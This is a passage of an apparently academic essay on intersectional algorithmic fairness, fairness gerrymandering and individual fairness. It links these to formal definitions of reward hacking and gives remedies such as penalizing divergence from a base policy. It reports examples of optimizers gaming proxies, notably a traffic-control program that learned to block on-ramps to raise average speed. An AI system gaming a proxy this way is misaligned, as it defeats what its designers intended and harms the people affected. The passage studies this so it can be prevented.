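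Some people don't appear in the statistics. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of going through airport body scanners as a nonbinary person. The operator has to choose "male" or "female", and the machine compares the passenger's body with a norm for that sex, so it raises an alarm either way. Nobody can compare the false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers with the rate for others if the system has no nonbinary category.

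Finally, Kong denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which a 2018 survey found that Black people earned only 1.1% of doctorates. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. Kong thinks it may need to admit two or all three of the women to counteract the field's history.

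This proposal weakens Kong's own dilemma. A higher admission rate for Black women is still a rule about a chosen group, so Kong also has to explain which other groups should get a higher rate. Kong proposes working with affected communities to study how oppression works. If such a study can justify protecting Black women but not graduates of West Coast universities, the choice of where to stop need not be arbitrary, although the reasons for it will be political as well as statistical. Statistics on attributes have also achieved more than Kong suggests, judging by the improvements after *Gender Shades*.

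### Three proposals for where to stop

Kearns and colleagues protect every subgroup that a bounded class of rules can describe in terms of the protected attributes. They set the bound by what an auditor can reliably estimate, so where they stop adding groups doesn't depend on whose cause is most deserving.

Kearns and colleagues' definition of fairness depends on a list of protected attributes, which they take as given. One of their examples is Facebook's policy on hate speech, which protected any group that could be described by combining listed attributes such as race, sex, religious affiliation and serious disease. Black women therefore counted as a group of their own. The list they quote omits age and social class, so no combination of its attributes could describe elderly people or poor women.

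Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any recorded feature to define a subgroup, whether or not it is sensitive. They note that this avoids singling out groups by sensitive attributes, which is illegal in some settings. Under this approach, Kong's company would not have to decide whether graduates of West Coast universities deserve protection. If the class of subgroups includes these graduates and there are enough of them, their scores must be accurate.

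But accuracy may be the wrong goal. Kong's company rarely promoted Asian women, and an accurate score would predict that this will continue. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important problem that multicalibration does not address, and suggest studying corrections that a developer could apply to a multicalibrated score. The choice of features also affects what counts as accurate, so a developer could satisfy the rule by deleting a feature that would have shown some people's scores to be far too low.

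The third proposal changes what the rule requires of each group. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) start from the shortage of data in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They count 2,592 intersectional groups from six attributes, including ethnic background, with nine categories, and nationality or locality, with twelve. They argue that a fairness measure should not set a lower standard for disadvantaged groups, should apply one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward a developer for collecting less data or making deliberate mistakes.

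They share Foulds and colleagues' objection to gamma-unfairness and add that it may discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects enough data on the subgroup to double its share, the gap rises to about 0.014, and a model that passed a limit of 0.01 now fails it. This incentive exists only if the weights come from a sample that the developer controls. An auditor who knows the subgroup's share of the real population can use that share as the weight instead.

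Himmelreich and colleagues propose to require that a model be good enough for every group, not equally good. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, they calculate a margin of error of

1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

An optimist presumes that the model is fair, adds the margin of error to the measured accuracy for each relevant group, and rates the model by the lowest result. A pessimist presumes that the model is unfair and subtracts the margin instead. For a group with a measured accuracy of 80%, the optimist's figure is 93% if the group has 25 members and 83% if it has 400. The pessimist's figures are 67% and 77%. The required accuracy doesn't depend on how the model performs for other groups, so a developer can't pass by making the model worse for a better-off group, which a parity rule allows.

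The proposal leaves open how much accuracy is enough and who should bear the burden of proof. The formula also fails for the smallest groups. If a group's only member gets a wrong prediction, both m and the margin are zero, so even the optimist must rate the whole model zero. Wilson's interval, a better standard method, would put the upper limit for that group at about 73%.

Himmelreich and colleagues also don't define the "relevant" groups. If these are only groups defined by a single attribute, a developer can gerrymander sufficiency as easily as parity. Suppose the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, and a model is right for all Black men and white women but only 60% of Black women and white men. Its accuracy is 80% for men, women, Black people and white people. With enough data, the model passes a requirement of 75% even though its accuracy is only 60% for half the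 population.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) recommends allowing a small difference between groups, for example up to five percentage points between racial groups, instead of demanding exact parity. This makes it easier to satisfy many constraints at once, but it doesn't help decide which groups the constraints should cover.

None of these proposals gives a method for choosing the features that define the groups. In practice, the organization under scrutiny often makes this choice, because it decides what to record. For example, a lender that never asks about disability can't fail a test for bias against disabled applicants.

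### Whether individual fairness escapes the problem

Individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people must receive similar treatment, needs no list of groups. But Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that a developer can gerrymander it too when a system predicts scores. Räz means that the developer can alter the scores so that they still satisfy individual fairness but change another measure of fairness more for one group than for another.

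The proof works because individual fairness only limits how far apart two people's scores may be, so any change that never moves two scores further apart preserves it. Räz studies two such changes, both applied to a range of scores in which one group is overrepresented. A local contraction gives everyone in the range the same score and shifts the scores above it down to close the gap. A folding map reverses the order within the range and shifts the higher scores down further than a contraction does.

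In this constructed example, the range is 0.5 to 0.6. Groups A and B start with the same average score.

| Original score | Share of group A | Share of group B | After contraction | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 80% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 40% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average, group A | | | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Average, group B | | | 0.50 | 0.48 |

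Both groups' average score was originally 0.52. The contraction creates a four-point gap between the averages and the folding map creates an eight-point gap, although neither moves any two people's scores further apart. After folding, the members of group A who had scored 0.60 rank below the members of group B who had scored 0.45.

An auditor can detect folding by checking whether the order of scores has changed. A contraction is harder to spot because it doesn't reverse anyone's order, and Räz notes that it may arise innocently when a developer sorts scores into a few risk bands. Both alterations require the groups' score distributions to differ. They can also harm people outside the targeted group, such as the top fifth of group B in this example.

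This is a weaker failure than the original kind of gerrymandering. A classifier that accepts all Black men and no Black women can satisfy marginal fairness, but it violates individual fairness if the similarity metric treats equally qualified men and women as close. Räz's alterations cannot separate similar people in this way, but they can give a strong applicant nearly the same score as a weak one, because individual fairness does not require dissimilar people to be treated differently. Even a college that gives every applicant the same low score and rejects them all satisfies individual fairness.

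The metric itself leaves more room for abuse. Suppose the data identify each person uniquely, for example by fingerprints, and the metric puts any two people at a distance of 1. Räz proves that if scores can differ by at most 1, every scoring rule is then individually fair, including one that gives all Black women a score of zero. At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance zero forces the system to treat everyone alike.

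Räz also considers a version of individual fairness without a hand-made metric, in which people with the same true probability of an outcome must receive the same prediction. This doesn't help much when the data are detailed, because few people then have exactly the same probability. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be open to public debate, and Räz agrees that making it explicit has value. But choosing a metric, much like choosing groups, requires deciding which differences between people may justify treating them differently. Räz recommends combining individual and group rules, since each can block some manipulations that the other permits.

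### Whether "gaming" is the right word

Some accounts make gerrymandering sound deliberate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), for example, describes a classifier that "can be engineered to appear fair", whereas Kearns and colleagues explicitly include accidental cases. The lender who maximized profit under marginal fairness shows why people use the word "gaming". The lender met the rule exactly and earned more by excluding Black women than by accepting everyone. This behavior fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, which does not mention intention.

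The argument against calling this gaming is that a training algorithm minimizes loss rather than searching for loopholes, and would have produced the fair classifier if that had given a lower loss. The same pattern of unfairness can also arise when there is no rule to evade, for example when a linear model leaves out an interaction between race and gender.

Both descriptions apply to the lender. It rejected all Black women before the rule existed, so the rule merely failed to end their exclusion, which is not gaming. It had accepted all white men, however, and began rejecting them only because this was the most profitable way to comply, which is fair to call gaming.

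Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that avoids the question of intent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J₁ be a policy's value by the measure that the designer uses (the proxy) and J₂ its value by the measure that the designer cares about. The two measures are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

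Some change to the policy improves it by the proxy but worsens it by the true measure. This can be true even if the optimizer has not found that change or the best policy by either measure.

Two rows of the lender's table satisfy this definition. When the lender adopts marginal fairness, the proxy improves, because the measured gap by race and by gender falls from 0.5 to 0. If the regulator wanted equal treatment in the four cells, the outcome gets worse, because their mean deviation from the overall acceptance rate rises from 0.375 to 0.5. If the regulator cared only about Black women's shortfall, the same change would be an improvement, because the shortfall falls from 75 points to 50. The measures would still be hackable, because other pairs of policies satisfy the definition. For example, a lender could start by accepting 40% of Black women and 50% of everyone else, then switch to accepting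 all Black men and white women and no one else. The gap would disappear, but Black women's shortfall would rise from 7.5 points to 50.

Skalse and colleagues show that small changes can make a proxy hackable. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic, worth 1, earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. If the robot may also act at random, even the two-room reward becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a true value of 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and earns nothing.

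They prove more generally that, if the optimizer may use any randomized policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers rewards that add up over situations, such as overall accuracy with extra weight on listed groups. If a developer's weights rank some classifiers differently from the intended weights, and the classifier can treat each kind of case separately, the objective is hackable. The theorem doesn't cover gaps between groups or worst-group losses, because they aren't sums of this kind, but the definition can still be applied to them directly, as with the lender.

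Almost any group-based objective is therefore hackable in principle, so the label is a poor guide to actual harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable objective may never be hacked. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. This definition compares the optimized policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces, but optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

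The comparison with a base policy suits group objectives because it separates harm that the objective caused from harm that was already there. If the base policy is the lender's behaviour before the rule, the true reward fell when measured by mean deviation but rose when measured by Black women's shortfall. Whether the result counts as hacking therefore depends on what the regulator wanted, and no one can settle that until the regulator says so. The correlation requirement is harder to apply to group objectives because it concerns rewards for single actions, while a gap between groups is a property of the whole classifier.

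### When an optimizer gains from the loophole

The lender's case can be generalized to any objective computed over chosen groups. Suppose the designer wants even treatment within each group. An optimizer will gain by departing from it under three conditions:

1. The objective uses only an average for each listed group, so some changes in treatment within the groups leave every measured figure the same.
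2. Complying as the designer intended costs the optimizer something, and one of those unmeasured changes would reduce the cost.
3. The optimizer can detect the relevant differences between people or cases, directly or through other features.

The lender can make an unmeasured change by accepting one more Black man and one more white woman, and one fewer Black woman and one fewer white man. The total number of loans and the averages by race and by gender stay the same, and the lender gains 1 + 1 + 5 − 4 = 3. If this sum were negative, the lender would gain by making the opposite change, so the incentive disappears only when the sum is exactly zero.

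A lender with a fixed number of loans therefore has a reason to use the loophole whenever race and gender interact in the payoffs, however weakly. The lender in the original example, which could accept everyone, had that reason only when the interaction was stronger. University places, jobs and advertising impressions are also limited in number, so gerrymandering is more likely there than the original example suggests.

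These conditions describe an incentive, but imperfect training may not find the change that would improve the objective. Harm can also occur when some of the conditions are not met, since neglect can persist even when it does not improve the objective.

A simulation described by Laidlaw and colleagues meets all three conditions without involving any protected group. A program controlled a few self-driving cars to help regulate motorway traffic. Its reward was the average speed of all vehicles, but the true goal was to minimize total commuting time. The program learned to block the on-ramps, so the motorway traffic sped up while the cars behind the blockage stood still. The average covered both sets of cars, stopping some cars raised it more easily than improving the flow for everyone, and the program could tell where the cars were.

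### Which remedies carry over

Each condition suggests a remedy. Listing more groups leaves fewer changes unmeasured, and this works for any objective if someone can describe the groups and collect enough data on them. In the motorway example, the developer could have measured waiting time on the ramps separately.

Another remedy is to choose a rule that interferes little with the developer's goals. Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, so a developer who profits from accuracy has little reason to evade it. This approach works for predictions but not for parity rules on scarce loans or jobs, where giving more to one group leaves less for another.

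A developer can also withhold the features that reveal the differences. Wu and colleagues point out that removing a protected attribute is not enough when other features correlate with it. Removing those features too may discard useful information, and an auditor still needs the protected attribute to check the result.

The last remedy limits optimization instead of the objective. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies or controlling how hard the system optimizes. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by penalizing distance from the base policy. They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence χ², which grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, they prove that

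true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of more than 0.6 guarantees some true gain.

In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Optimizing average speed without a penalty lowered the true reward to −57,380. With one version of the penalty, it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report the result for the best penalty strength, which they chose using the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

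For fairness rules, this remedy is better at preventing new harm than at ending existing harm. Staying close to the policy of a lender that already rejects all Black women would preserve their exclusion. The remedy also protects small subgroups less than large ones. Suppose the base policy accepts everyone with 50% probability, and a new policy rejects every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population. The divergence is then 0.01, compared with 1 for rejecting the whole population. The penalty uses the square root of the divergence, so it is 0.1 instead of 1. That is more protection than a weight proportional to the subgroup's size would give, but a large enough profit could still outweigh the penalty.
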